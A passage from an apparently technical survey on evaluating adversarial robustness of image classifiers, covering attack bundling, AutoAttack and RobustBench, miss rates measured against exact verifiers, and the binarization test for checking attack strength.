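| 3 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| 4 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, so the lowest figure is 50%. But the tester has found an adversarial example for each of the four inputs, so the correct figure is 0%.

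Write R_a for empirical robustness under attack a. The two calculations are

lowest single result = min over a of (average over x of R_a),

combined result = average over x of (min over a of R_a).

Taking the minimum over the attacks at each input and then averaging never gives a higher result than averaging the values for any one attack, because each minimum is at most that attack's value at the same input. As at a single input, the result also cannot fall below the absolute robustness. If the tester has already run all the attacks, combining them input by input requires no further runs.

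Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, called this "attack bundling" and showed how much reporting only the best single attack can understate the error rate. Suppose there are n inputs and n attacks, where attack 1 breaks only input 1, attack 2 breaks only input 2, and so on. Each attack has an error rate of 1/n, but the combined error rate is 100% because each input has an attack that breaks it. With 1,000 inputs and attacks, a tester who reports the best single attack would put the error at 0.1%, and the understatement approaches 100 percentage points as n grows.

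Averaging the error rates over the attacks is no better. Goodfellow gives the example of a model with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. The mean is about 38%, but a real attacker would use the attack that works 99% of the time. Croce and colleagues list this kind of averaging among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

Carlini and colleagues recommend the input-by-input calculation for evaluating defences, but add that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. Goodfellow similarly found that, on an MNIST model, combining a 40-step PGD attack, a 1,000-step one and random noise was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone. He got a larger gain by adding random restarts, which are also a form of bundling, since each restart is in effect another attack.

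The combined figure assumes an attacker who can try everything and keep what works. Someone with a copy of the model can do this in private. Goodfellow notes some exceptions, such as an attacker who has very little time once the input is known, or whose account the operator will ban after a few suspicious attempts. None of these limits affects absolute robustness, so the combined figure is always the right one for estimating ρ.

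### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, turned this rule into a standard tool called AutoAttack. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings, and it counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with the usual loss.
- Auto-PGD with a loss that compares the model's scores for different classes and does not change if someone multiplies all the scores by a constant. It aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
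- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help. It needs the model's scores but no gradients.

Croce and Hein give two reasons for using such different attacks. An attack may fail almost completely on some models, and attacks with similar success rates may break different inputs. Their results suggest that the first reason matters far more. On most of the models in their main comparison, robust accuracy under the combined attacks was less than 0.1 percentage points lower than under the best single attack. The largest difference was on a CIFAR-10 model, where robust accuracy was 29.10% under the best single attack and 26.93% under the combination.

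Relying on the wrong attack could overstate robustness by much more. On another CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD gave a robust accuracy of 89.48% with the usual loss and 0% with the other loss. FAB and Square Attack each did at least 59 points worse than the best of the four attacks on at least one model. The tester doesn't know in advance which attack will fail, so the main reason to run all four is to avoid depending on one that does.

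Croce and Hein found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 models without random components, and for 13 of them it was lower by more than 10 points. Even so, they proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack as its standard test. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the previous ones. This saves computing time, and the images left at the end are those that survived all four. The order of the attacks affects how long the test takes but doesn't change the final number, apart from random variation.

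RobustBench excludes some kinds of models because they can make standard attacks fail without being more robust. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, must always give the same output for the same input, and must not run an optimization procedure while classifying. Croce and colleagues say they would relax these rules if reliable standard tests for such models appeared.

Even among permitted models, AutoAttack can miss many adversarial examples. One model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack cut to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, and the figure fell to 7.40%. The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy found for each model. This column is better for estimating ρ because it combines AutoAttack with every other evaluation on record.

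AutoAttack was still the usual choice in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of the reference benchmark, and Salvatore and colleagues used it to score their networks. Some researchers run a reduced version to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 2,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and left out FAB, which had posed little threat to the models. Its figures were about 0.5 points above those on the leaderboard. The smaller sample raises the sampling margin from about 1 point to about 2, and the weaker search tends to push the result upwards.

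A fixed set of attacks also becomes dated. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of the field that includes a testing framework, ranks the belief that such a set represents safety as the field's riskiest untested assumption. Talluri argues that if this belief is false, all leaderboard rankings are "temporally bounded artifacts", and cites a newer attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

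The criticism is fair for rankings. If two models score 61% and 60%, a new attack that breaks an extra 5% of inputs on the first model and none on the second reverses their order. Developers who know the test in advance may also end up with models that resist its four attacks better than they resist other attacks. But an old result is still a valid upper bound on ρ. If AutoAttack found adversarial examples for 40% of a model's inputs in 2020, those examples still work, and ρ for those test inputs is still at most 60%. A stronger attack changes how close to ρ we should think that 60% is.

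Researchers have also tried to choose the attacks better. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces the hand-picked set with an automatic search for good combinations. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a benchmark that ranks attacks by how close each one comes to the best combined result of all the tested attacks.

### What an average hides

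Two models with the same ρ can be weak on different inputs. If both have ρ = 60%, the share of inputs on which both are robust could be from 20% to 60%. One model might be robust on 60% of the images in every class, while the other is robust on 90% of the images in half the classes and 30% in the rest. For someone who needs to recognize one of the weaker classes, the second model is much worse.

Croce and colleagues found large differences of this kind between classes. Many of the CIFAR-10 models they examined were much less robust on deer than their accuracy on unchanged images of deer would suggest. Differences between classes generally shrank as robust accuracy rose, but the training method MART produced noticeably larger differences than other methods with a similar robust accuracy of around 57%.

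An average over several perturbation sets can also hide weaknesses. Talluri tested ten leaderboard models built to resist maximum-norm attacks against other kinds of change as well. Their robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over all the kinds than in the maximum norm alone, and 23.5 points lower for the kind that hurt each model most. An attacker who could choose the most harmful kind for each image would reduce accuracy by at least that much.

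A single value of ρ also describes only one radius. Consider two hypothetical models:

| Radius ε | Robust accuracy of model A | Robust accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 2/255 | 64% | 84% |
| 8/255 | 60% | 60% |
| 12/255 | 57% | 25% |

Models A and B look the same at the standard radius of 8/255, but they differ at other radii. Model A fails on about a quarter of all inputs under changes of at most two brightness steps, though most of the inputs that survive at 8/255 also survive much larger changes. Model B withstands small changes much better, then deteriorates quickly as the changes grow. Which model is preferable depends on how large a change the attacker can make, so the score at 8/255 cannot determine the choice.

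### Robust accuracy as a curve

To see these differences, testers can plot robust accuracy against ε. In terms of the minimum adversarial distance d(x), the absolute curve is

ρ(ε) = the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which d(x) > ε.

The curve starts at the clean accuracy, since ε = 0 permits no change, and never rises as ε grows, because a larger ball contains all the images in a smaller one. The curve also gives the common summaries based on distance. The median distance to an adversarial example is the radius at which the curve falls to 50%. The average distance is the area under the curve, if misclassified inputs count as distance zero.

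An attack gives an empirical curve, ρ_A(ε), that lies on or above the absolute one. With an attack such as FAB, which looks for the smallest harmful change, one run per input is enough. The tester sorts the inputs by the distance at which the attack succeeded and counts how many survive at each ε. PGD works at one fixed radius, so the simple approach is to repeat it for every ε on the plot. Carlini and colleagues instead suggest a binary search for each input. If PGD succeeds at 8/255, the tester tries 4/255 next, and if PGD fails, the tester tries a larger radius.

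*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack at each of several radii on 1,024 images per model. With that many images, the rate measured at each radius has a sampling margin of up to about 3 percentage points.

The curve can also reveal search error. If ρ_A rises as ε grows, the attack must have missed at least one adversarial example at the larger radius, because every adversarial example within the smaller radius also lies within the larger one. A tester can correct this part of the curve by counting each success at all larger radii as well. But the rise is also a sign that the attack works poorly and may have missed other adversarial examples at both radii.

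Very large radii provide another check. Once ε reaches about half the brightness scale, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey square. The model gives that square a single label, so it can be absolutely robust only on images of that one class. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, ρ is therefore at most 10%. If the robust accuracy measured with an attack is 30% at this radius, it is at least 20 percentage points too high. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the plot until the attack succeeds on every input, and concluding that the tester has applied the attack incorrectly if it never does.

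## How far do attacks overestimate robustness where the truth is known?

On a small enough network, a verifier can determine absolute robustness at nearly every test input, so researchers can count the vulnerable inputs that an attack missed. In one experiment PGD missed 43% of the vulnerable inputs, while in another a different attack missed none. Before comparing such results, we need to separate two quantities that are both called "failure rate".

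### Two kinds of failure rate

Zhang and Sun write that the failure rate of an attack can serve as an estimate of a classifier's expected robustness. Salvatore and colleagues use the "failure probability" of a group of attacks in the same way. Both mean the share of inputs on which the attack found nothing. If the tester counts only correctly classified inputs, this is the raw failure rate, ρ_A / c. If the tester counts all inputs and treats ordinary mistakes as broken, it is ρ_A. Either way, a high figure makes the model look good. (Zhang and Sun later write that the attack's success rate overestimates robustness. This must be a slip, because a model that the attack always broke would then look perfectly robust.)

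The miss rate, m, is the share of vulnerable inputs for which the attack found no adversarial example. The higher the miss rate, the weaker the attack and the more it overestimates robustness.

The raw failure rate and the miss rate can be very different. Suppose two models each classify 90 of 100 inputs correctly, and the attack breaks 30 of those 90 on each model. The raw failure rate is 60/90, or 67%, for both, so a tester who has only the attack's results cannot tell the models apart. On the first model, only the 30 broken inputs were vulnerable, so the miss rate is 0% and ρ is 60%. On the second model, all 90 inputs were vulnerable, so the attack missed 60 of 90, which makes the miss rate 67% and ρ 0%.

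The second model is also the worst possible case, because the miss rate cannot exceed the raw failure rate and equals it only when every input that survives the attack is vulnerable.

### From the miss rate to the overestimate

The link between the miss rate and the overestimate is elementary arithmetic. It holds for any attack that stays inside the perturbation set. The inputs that survive an attack are the robust ones, whose share is ρ, and the vulnerable ones that the attack missed, whose share is m · v. Therefore

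ρ_A = ρ + m · v, and so ρ_A − ρ = m · v.

The overestimate is large only if many inputs are vulnerable and the attack misses a large share of them. An attack that misses half of the vulnerable inputs overestimates robust accuracy by 1 percentage point if 2% of all inputs are vulnerable, and by 40 points if 80% are.

A tester does not know v, but can eliminate it. The attack succeeds on the vulnerable inputs that it does not miss, so

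c − ρ_A = (1 − m) · v.

Solving this for v and substituting the result into ρ = c − v gives

ρ = c − (c − ρ_A) / (1 − m).

Suppose clean accuracy is 90%, empirical robust accuracy is 60% and the miss rate is 25%. The attack broke 30% of all inputs, which is three quarters of the vulnerable ones, so 40% of all inputs are vulnerable. Absolute robust accuracy is 90% − 40% = 50%, so the empirical figure is 10 points too high.

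The correction grows faster than the miss rate m. With the same c and ρ_A, ρ is 57% at a miss rate of 10%, 30% at 50%, and 0% at two thirds. A rough estimate of m may be enough when m is small, but a small error changes ρ much more when m is large.

### How a verifier finds the truth

To measure m, researchers need to know which inputs are vulnerable, including those on which the attack failed. They use verifiers, which are either complete or incomplete. If a sound verifier of either kind certifies an input, the model is robust at that input. Given enough time, a complete verifier certifies every robust input and finds an adversarial example for every other one. An incomplete verifier leaves some robust inputs uncertified, so the share of certified inputs, called certified robust accuracy, is a lower bound on ρ, while ρ_A is an upper bound.

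Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, distinguish complete and incomplete verifiers by the set of outputs each works with. A complete verifier uses exactly the outputs that the network can produce when an attacker may make any permitted change to the input. An incomplete verifier uses a larger set that is easier to describe. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, the network is robust. If it does contain one, the network may or may not be able to produce that answer.

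A tiny example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the attacker controls one number x between −1 and 1, and the right class leads the wrong one by

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

One of the two ReLU units is always off, so the lead never falls below 0.5 and the model is robust. Interval arithmetic, one of the simplest incomplete methods, finds the range of each unit separately. It gives each unit a range from 0 to 1, which allows both to be fully on at once, so its lower bound on the lead is −0.5 and it can't certify the model.

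Tjeng and colleagues built a complete verifier by turning the question into a mixed-integer linear program. This is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. The conversion works as follows:

1. Write the perturbation set as inequalities. Each changed brightness value must lie within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.
2. Copy the network's additions and multiplications by constants, which are already linear.
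3. For each ReLU unit, find a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its input z. If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and its output is 0. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and its output is z. Otherwise, add a switch a that must be either 0 or 1.
4. Require some wrong class to score higher than the right one.

Four inequalities connect the switch to the unit's output, y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, and y ≤ z − l · (1 − a).

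If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The program therefore reproduces the network exactly, so any solution is an adversarial example, and a proof that no solution exists is a certificate of robustness.

Standard solvers handle such programs by branch and bound. They first let every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that is quick to solve. If this easier problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise the solver picks a switch, tries it at 0 and at 1, and repeats this on both branches. In the example above, the easier problem limits the two units to at most (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Their sum is therefore at most 1, so the solver can certify a lead of at least 0.5 without branching. Tjeng and colleagues found that more than 95% of images also needed no branching on one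 of their MNIST networks.

In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with every undecided ReLU unit. Verification time therefore depends more on the number of undecided units than on the network's size. One network had 48,064 ReLU units, but on average only about 312 were undecided per image. Two smaller networks had the same design, with 4,804 units each, but were trained differently. The first had about 121 undecided units and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify, while the second had about 546 and took 136 seconds.

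### How many vulnerable inputs PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues then compared their verifier with PGD. Four of their networks were small MNIST digit classifiers with the same design, which had two convolutional layers and a final hidden layer of 100 units. All four used certified training, which minimizes a provable upper bound on the loss that any permitted change could cause. They were trained and tested at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the maximum norm, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

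For all four networks, the verifier produced either an adversarial example or a certificate for every test image. It also found an adversarial example wherever PGD had, so the difference between the two error rates is the share of images on which PGD missed one. Both error rates include mistakes on unchanged images, which we have to subtract before calculating the miss rate.

| ε | Clean error | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable inputs, v | Missed by PGD | Miss rate, m |
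|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 2.49% | 0.27% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 6.45% | 1.14% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 14.39% | 3.09% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 22.85% | 9.76% | 43% |

At ε = 0.4, for example, 48.98 − 26.13 = 22.85% of the images were vulnerable. PGD found adversarial examples for 39.22 − 26.13 = 13.09% and missed the other 9.76%, so m = 9.76 / 22.85, or 43%. PGD gave a robust accuracy of 60.8%, but the true value was 51.0%.

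The miss rate at ε = 0.1 comes from only about 250 vulnerable images, so its sampling margin is roughly 4 percentage points. The margin at ε = 0.4 is about 2 points. The rise from 11% to 43% is far too large to be sampling error, but the difference in radius may not explain it, because each row describes a different network.

The raw failure rate is also a poor guide to the miss rate. In these results, it fell from 98% to 94%, 87% and 82% as ε grew, while the miss rate rose, because the number of vulnerable images grew faster than the number PGD broke.

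A miss rate from one network can be a poor correction for another. If a tester had used the 11% miss rate measured at ε = 0.1 to correct the PGD result at ε = 0.4, the formula would have lowered robust accuracy from 60.8% to 59.2%, removing only about a sixth of the overestimate.

The best earlier certificates for these networks were further from the exact error than PGD was. At ε = 0.4, they could only show that the error was at most 62.49%, 13.5 points above the exact figure, while PGD was 9.8 points below it. PGD was also closer at the other three radii, although the networks had been trained for exactly this kind of certificate. Incomplete verifiers did even worse on two very small MNIST networks without robust training, where the largest radius they could certify was on average less than half the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. A large gap between an attack and a certificate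 therefore doesn't show that the attack accounts for most of it.

Tjeng and colleagues' results for their other networks give a similar range of miss rates. A fully connected MNIST network trained on PGD's adversarial examples had a miss rate of 12% at ε = 0.1. Another MNIST network, trained with a different certified method, had a miss rate of at least 28% at the same radius. The verifier ran out of time on many of that network's images, so the true rate may be much higher.

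For two CIFAR-10 networks, the miss rate is known to within a few percentage points. It was between 15% and 18% for one network at 2/255, and between 18% and 23% for the other at 8/255. The low end of each range assumes that all the undecided images were robust, and the high end assumes that none were. The network tested at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of only 27%, so a miss rate of about 20% inflated its estimated robustness by only about 1 point.

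These rates apply only to the version of PGD that Tjeng and colleagues ran. Their study came before AutoAttack, whose four attacks would probably have missed fewer of the same inputs.

### The same misses with other denominators

The miss rate divides the missed inputs by the vulnerable inputs. A tester could choose another denominator, with very different results:

| ε | Missed, as a share of all inputs | As a share of inputs that survived PGD | As a share of all failures, including ordinary mistakes | As a share of vulnerable inputs |
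|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 6% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 11% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 12% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 9.8% | 16% | 20% | 43% |

The share of all inputs is the overestimate. The share of surviving inputs is the probability that an image is vulnerable given that PGD failed on it, which matters to someone relying on a single failed attack. For most of these networks this probability is low, because most of the images were robust.

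The share of all failures that an attack finds includes images the network misclassifies without any attack. At ε = 0.4, these were 26% of the images and more than half of the network's failures. PGD didn't have to search for adversarial examples in these cases, so counting them as successes lowers its apparent miss rate from 43% to 20%. Judging how well an attack searches, or using the correction formula, requires dividing by the number of vulnerable inputs.

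### Which inputs PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues also looked at how PGD's success depends on d(x), the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They grouped the vulnerable images on the four networks by d(x), in bins 0.01 wide, and ran PGD once on each image from a random starting point. PGD succeeded very often where d(x) was small, but its success rate fell sharply as d(x) approached ε.

They offer a geometric explanation. PGD succeeds if it starts in a region from which its search leads to an adversarial example. If the nearest adversarial example is close to the original image, adversarial examples probably fill more of the perturbation set, and more starting points lead to them. If it is close to the edge of the set, they may fill only a small corner. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, though, because even at the same distance, well inside the smaller of the two radii, PGD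 did worse on networks trained for larger radii.

This pattern makes the misses less serious in one respect. An image whose nearest adversarial example lies at 0.98ε is vulnerable at ε but robust at 0.97ε. If all the images that PGD missed had a d(x) above some slightly smaller radius ε′, then every image that survived PGD at ε would be robust at ε′, so ρ_A(ε) would be at most ρ(ε′). The attack's result would overestimate robustness at ε but would still be a valid lower bound on robustness at ε′.

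However, Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit PGD's tendency to miss adversarial examples just inside ε. A network could appear robust to PGD if its training moved as many adversarial examples as possible to that distance.

### How close seven attacks came to the exact distance

Marro and Lombardi reached a much more favourable conclusion about attacks. They tested whether attacks can estimate d(x) itself, rather than whether they succeed at one radius. They ran seven attacks (PGD, five other search methods and random noise) on about 2,300 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept the closest adversarial example found for each image. They then computed the exact distance with the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.

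Across nine small networks for each dataset, the combined attacks overestimated the true distance by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. With faster settings, which took about eight hours on a single desktop computer, the averages were 4.7% and 2.0%. The average error for individual networks ranged from 0.2% to 9.5%. With the slower settings, the error was less than one brightness step for 98% of the CIFAR-10 images and 80% of the MNIST images.

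Single attacks did far worse. With the slower settings, PGD alone overestimated the distance by 11% on MNIST and 19% on CIFAR-10. DeepFool, the best single attack on CIFAR-10, overestimated it by 6%.

An attack that usually performs poorly can still improve a combination of attacks. With the slower settings, the Brendel and Bethge attack overestimated distances on CIFAR-10 by about 500% on average. Yet leaving it out raised the combined error from 2.2% to 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.1% to 6.8% on MNIST, so it must sometimes have found a closer adversarial example than all the other attacks. Leaving out random noise or the one-step fast gradient sign method made almost no difference.

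Marro and Lombardi published all the adversarial examples, from both the attacks and the verifier, as a dataset called UG100. Developers of new attacks can use it to check how close their attacks come to the exact distance, without repeating the computationally intensive verification.

The experiment may make attacks look better than they are. Marro and Lombardi left out images for which the verifier had not established the exact distance. These made up on average 12% of the images on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10, and 44% for one CIFAR-10 network. If images that are difficult for the verifier are also difficult for attacks, the true average errors are higher than reported.

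They also chose images at random and measured the distance to a change in the model's own prediction. The CIFAR-10 networks had clean accuracies of only 32% to 56%, so the averages include many images that the networks misclassified before any perturbation, which are not vulnerable in the sense used here.

### Why both results can be true

An error of 2% to 5% in distance is consistent with a miss rate of up to 43% because the two measure different things. If an attack always overestimates d(x) by 4%, then at radius ε it misses an adversarial example only when d(x) lies between about 0.96ε and ε, so that the true distance is at most ε but the attack's estimate is above ε.

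The miss rate is the share of vulnerable inputs that fall in this narrow band. If their distances are spread evenly between 0 and ε, the miss rate is about 4%. If half of them fall in the band, the same attack has a miss rate of 50%.

Training for a fixed radius might cause such crowding, since it does little to keep adversarial examples farther away than that radius. In a network that Tjeng and colleagues trained at 0.1, the number of undecided ReLU units rose sharply once the radius exceeded 0.102, which suggests that the effects of training can be closely tied to the radius used. This evidence is indirect, because the number of undecided units does not show where the adversarial examples are.

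The attacks also differed, since Tjeng and colleagues' miss rates are for PGD alone and Marro and Lombardi's main result is for seven attacks together. If distances were spread evenly, PGD's average distance errors of 11% and 19% would correspond to miss rates of about 10% and 16%, close to Tjeng and colleagues' 11% on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 15% to 18% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The networks and PGD settings were different, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that much of the apparent conflict comes from using one attack instead of seven.

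It does not explain the 43% at ε = 0.4. If the distances were evenly spread, PGD would have to overestimate d(x) by about 75% to miss that many. Either the distances were clustered near ε, or PGD was much less accurate on that network than on any that Marro and Lombardi tested. Their robust networks were trained at radii of only 0.05 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, so their favourable result may not hold for networks trained at much larger radii.

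Marro and Lombardi argue that a predictable error matters little, because a tester can correct for it. An attack that always overestimated the distance by 10% would be as useful as an exact method. The errors in their experiment were predictable. On average across the networks, a straight line fitted to the attacks' distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the exact distances.

They also tested a cautious correction, fitted so that the true distance would be shorter than the corrected one for only 1% of images. On images left out of the fitting, the share was between 0.9% and 1.3% in 35 of 36 combinations of network and attack settings, and 4.1% in the other. This is an impressive result, but they had to fit each correction to exact distances from the same network, so a tester who cannot compute exact distances for at least some inputs cannot use the method.

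### A case with no misses

A more recent experiment shows that an attack can find every vulnerable input in a test. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who may change only a few pixels, but may give those pixels any value. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. The paper's verifier divides the problem by which pixels the attacker changes and rules out many sets at once. It uses the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues only for cases it can't divide further.

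Before verification, they searched for adversarial examples with an attack called σ-zero. The verifier then tried to prove robustness for the images with no known adversarial example, so their results also set an upper limit on the attack's miss rate. The table adds up the results for the 11 networks they tested at all four pixel limits. They tested each network on 100 images from MNIST or its clothing counterpart, Fashion-MNIST, and 1,058 cases in total were correctly classified.

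| Pixels the attacker may change | Broken by the attack | Survived | Proved robust | Not proved robust | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 940 | 940 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 209 | 849 | 839 | 10 | at most 5% |
| 5 | 318 | 740 | 641 | 99 | at most 24% |
| 6 | 412 | 646 | 367 | 279 | at most 40% |

With three pixels, empirical and absolute robustness agreed in all 1,058 cases, so the attack never missed an adversarial example. The six-pixel results are much less informative about the attack because the verifier had a limit of 30 minutes per image and could not finish many of them. The rise from 0% to 40% reflects greater uncertainty, and the true miss rate could be close to zero in every row.

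Together with the MNIST results for PGD, this result shows that testers can't apply one standard miss rate to every attack. It doesn't show that σ-zero is a better attack than PGD in general, because the perturbation sets are different and the networks were small.

### How far exact verification reaches in 2026

Researchers can measure how often attacks miss only where verification works. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the main public comparison of verifiers, held in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, passes upper and lower linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor. When these bounds are too loose, it splits the problem using branch and bound. It still uses a mixed-integer program for some smaller networks. Two researchers built the second-place verifier in two months with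 an AI coding agent.

The report also gives results from α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks with certified training. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Across all six networks, 5% of the images remained undecided. We can get a range for ρ by adding the undecided images to the certified ones.

For a CIFAR-10 network tested at 8/255, the certified robust accuracy was 35.5% and only 1.3% of images were undecided, so ρ for this test set is between 35.5% and 36.8%. That range is narrow enough to measure an attack's overestimate to within about one percentage point. The tradeoff is a clean accuracy of only 57%.

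At 2/255, verification was less conclusive. One network had a clean accuracy of 83.5% and a ρ between 66.0% and 72.6%. A wider version had a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a ρ between 60.3% and 74.6%. The first network has the higher certified accuracy, but either could be more robust. The 2,994 undecided images across the six networks took more than 800 hours of computing.

The limits are tighter for other kinds of networks. The competition's vision transformers for CIFAR-10 had only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and the radius was 1/255. The designers selected images on which PGD had failed after 1,000 restarts and a simple verifier had found no proof of robustness. The residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet had between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters.

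The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, had 138 million parameters, but it was used in only 18 problems, and in some of these the attacker could change just one pixel. By comparison, the usual test of a CIFAR-10 model covers 10,000 images and allows changes to every value in each image. Benchmark problems may also go unsolved.

This biases what we know about miss rates, because most of the networks with exact results are small or were specially trained to be easier to verify. We can't tell from these results whether PGD's miss rate is higher or lower on large adversarially trained models.

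Even an exact result depends on numerical details. Many verifiers model the network using exact real numbers, but the network runs with rounded ones. If two classes have almost equal scores, the same image can get different labels if the software performs the operations in a different order. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking adversarial examples, so the rules could count both results as correct when one verifier proved a network robust and another found an "adversarial example". In 2026 the organizers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input, and an adversarial example could overturn another tool's proof only if it also passed the output check exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary can still depend on how the network is run.

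Verifiers can also contain programming errors, so the competition includes problems with known answers. One set turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into small networks. Another, SoundnessBench, includes problems with hidden counterexamples that its designers made difficult for PGD to find. If a verifier reports a proof for one of these problems, the proof must be wrong.

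## How can missed adversarial examples be counted when the truth is unknown?

Verifiers can reveal all of an attack's misses, but only on networks they can handle. For other networks, researchers can plant an adversarial example in a model and check whether the attack finds it, which measures the miss rate on examples the tester created. They can also run many attacks and treat an input as vulnerable if any of them breaks it. This gives a lower bound on an attack's miss rate for adversarial examples that already existed.

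### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a planting method called the binarization test. The tester modifies the model so that every test image has an adversarial example within ε, while keeping most of the original network. If the attack finds no adversarial example for an image, it has missed one.

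Most image classifiers consist of a feature extractor and a readout. The extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The readout is the last layer, and it computes a score for each class as a linear function of the features. The binarization test keeps the extractor and replaces the readout. For each test image x, the tester does the following:

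1. Draw random points inside the ball around x. Zimmermann and colleagues usually drew 999 and left a gap of 5% of ε below the surface, so at 8/255 each brightness value changes by at most 7.6 steps.
2. Draw a random corner of the ball, where every value has moved up or down by exactly ε. This is the planted adversarial example.
3. Compute the features of all these points, and train a new readout with two classes. It must put x and the inner points in one class and the corner point in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
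4. Run the original attack on the new two-class model, starting from x.
5. Run a random search on the same model for comparison.

The attack succeeds if it finds any point in the ball that the new model puts in the second class, whether or not that point is the planted one. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. The new model classifies every original image correctly and is vulnerable at all of them, so c and v are both 1 and ρ is 0. The model's empirical robust accuracy therefore equals the attack's miss rate m, and the test score is 1 − m.

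The random search in step 5 shows whether the test was hard enough. The new readout has a flat boundary in feature space, so a whole region around the planted point falls into the second class. If this region is large, even a poor attack will find it. A tester can shrink the region by drawing more inner points or by moving the boundary closer to the planted point. Planting several corner points makes the test easier.

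Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest settings and easing them until the attack succeeds on almost every image. An attack that never reaches that rate fails the test. Otherwise, the tester compares its success rate with that of the random search, which should be much lower. This comparison is essential because the tester chose settings at which the attack does well, and a 99% success rate would show little if random search reached 95%.

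### Defences with a detector

Some defences add a detector to reject inputs that look adversarial. An attack then has to change the label without triggering the detector, and the test needs two versions.

In the regular version, the tester redraws the corner point until the detector accepts it. The attack has to find a point that the new model puts in the second class and the detector accepts. But the defence's developers tuned the detector for the original classifier. It may reject almost nothing in the new problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass.

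The inverted version reverses the detector's decisions. The planted point is now one that the detector rejects, and the attack must find a rejected point in the second class. If the detector rarely rejects anything, an attack that ignores the detector will usually fail this version. Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to pass both versions and use the lower of the two scores.

### Eleven of thirteen evaluations failed

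Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test on the original evaluations of 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and a pass mark of 95%. Eleven evaluations failed the test. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of these eleven defences, so the failures would have been correct warnings about those nine.

The other two defences were a better trial of the test, because nobody had yet broken them. On the one by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images, although every image had one. Zimmermann and colleagues then found a mistake in the evaluation code that let some layers change their behaviour during the attack. They corrected it and increased the PGD steps from 20 to 75. The new attack succeeded on every planted case and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

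The second unbroken defence used a detector. The original attack on it scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one, and its code ignored the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack on both the classifier and the detector. This attack scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

Two evaluations passed the binarization test although stronger attacks had already broken the defences. One was for EMPIR, which combines several networks of different numerical precision. EMPIR's developers had set the attack to move each image away from the model's own prediction instead of the correct label, so the attack could correct the model's mistake on a misclassified image. The test can't reveal this fault because its two-class model never misclassifies the original image. For the other defence, even a random search succeeded on more than 75% of the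 images. Zimmermann and colleagues had already raised the number of inner points to 9,999 for this defence, and suspect the test would have needed many more.

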